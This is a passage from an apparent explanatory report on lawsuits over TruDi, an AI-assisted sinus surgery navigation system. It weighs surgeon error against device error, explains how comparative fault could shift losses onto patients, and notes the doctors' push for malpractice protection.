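In this example, one percentage point makes a $5 million difference. The last row shows why the dispute over who made TruDi could matter even if every company involved is solvent. If two companies share most of the blame but neither exceeds 50%, the patient bears the loss from Dean's share.

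The argument for surgical error rests on the surgeon's duty to know where the carotid artery is. The original scan stayed on the screen, and the manual told surgeons not to rely on the marker alone. If Dean did not realise he was near the carotid, as Ralph's lawyer told the court, a jury could see that as a failure of basic care when operating in the sphenoid sinus. Both patients had the same surgeon, while other surgeons were using the same software. His alleged warning about the AI would also count against him.

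The case for device error starts with the same statement from the hearing. Dean was an experienced sinus surgeon who had consulted on TruDi. If the screen showed his instrument in the wrong place, that could explain why he did not know he was near the artery. He could not have seen a balloon tip inside the sphenoid through the endoscope, and the curette recall is evidence that a software fault could misplace a tip on the screen. Where the bone is thin, even an error within the company's specification could have hidden contact with the artery.

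A jury could find both that TruDi gave wrong guidance and that Dean should have caught it. Doctors' organisations are uneasy about this kind of shared blame. The law firm Troutman Pepper (2024) reported that the American Medical Association had asked Congress to help shield doctors from malpractice claims over devices that use AI. That protection would push injured patients towards suing manufacturers, but manufacturers might still be able to blame the doctor at trial.

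If Dean is not a defendant, he will have no lawyer at the trial to defend his surgery. The plaintiffs would have to defend it themselves, because any fault the jury assigns to him could reduce what they collect. This would be harder for Fernihough, who also alleges that he knew before operating on her that the AI had problems.
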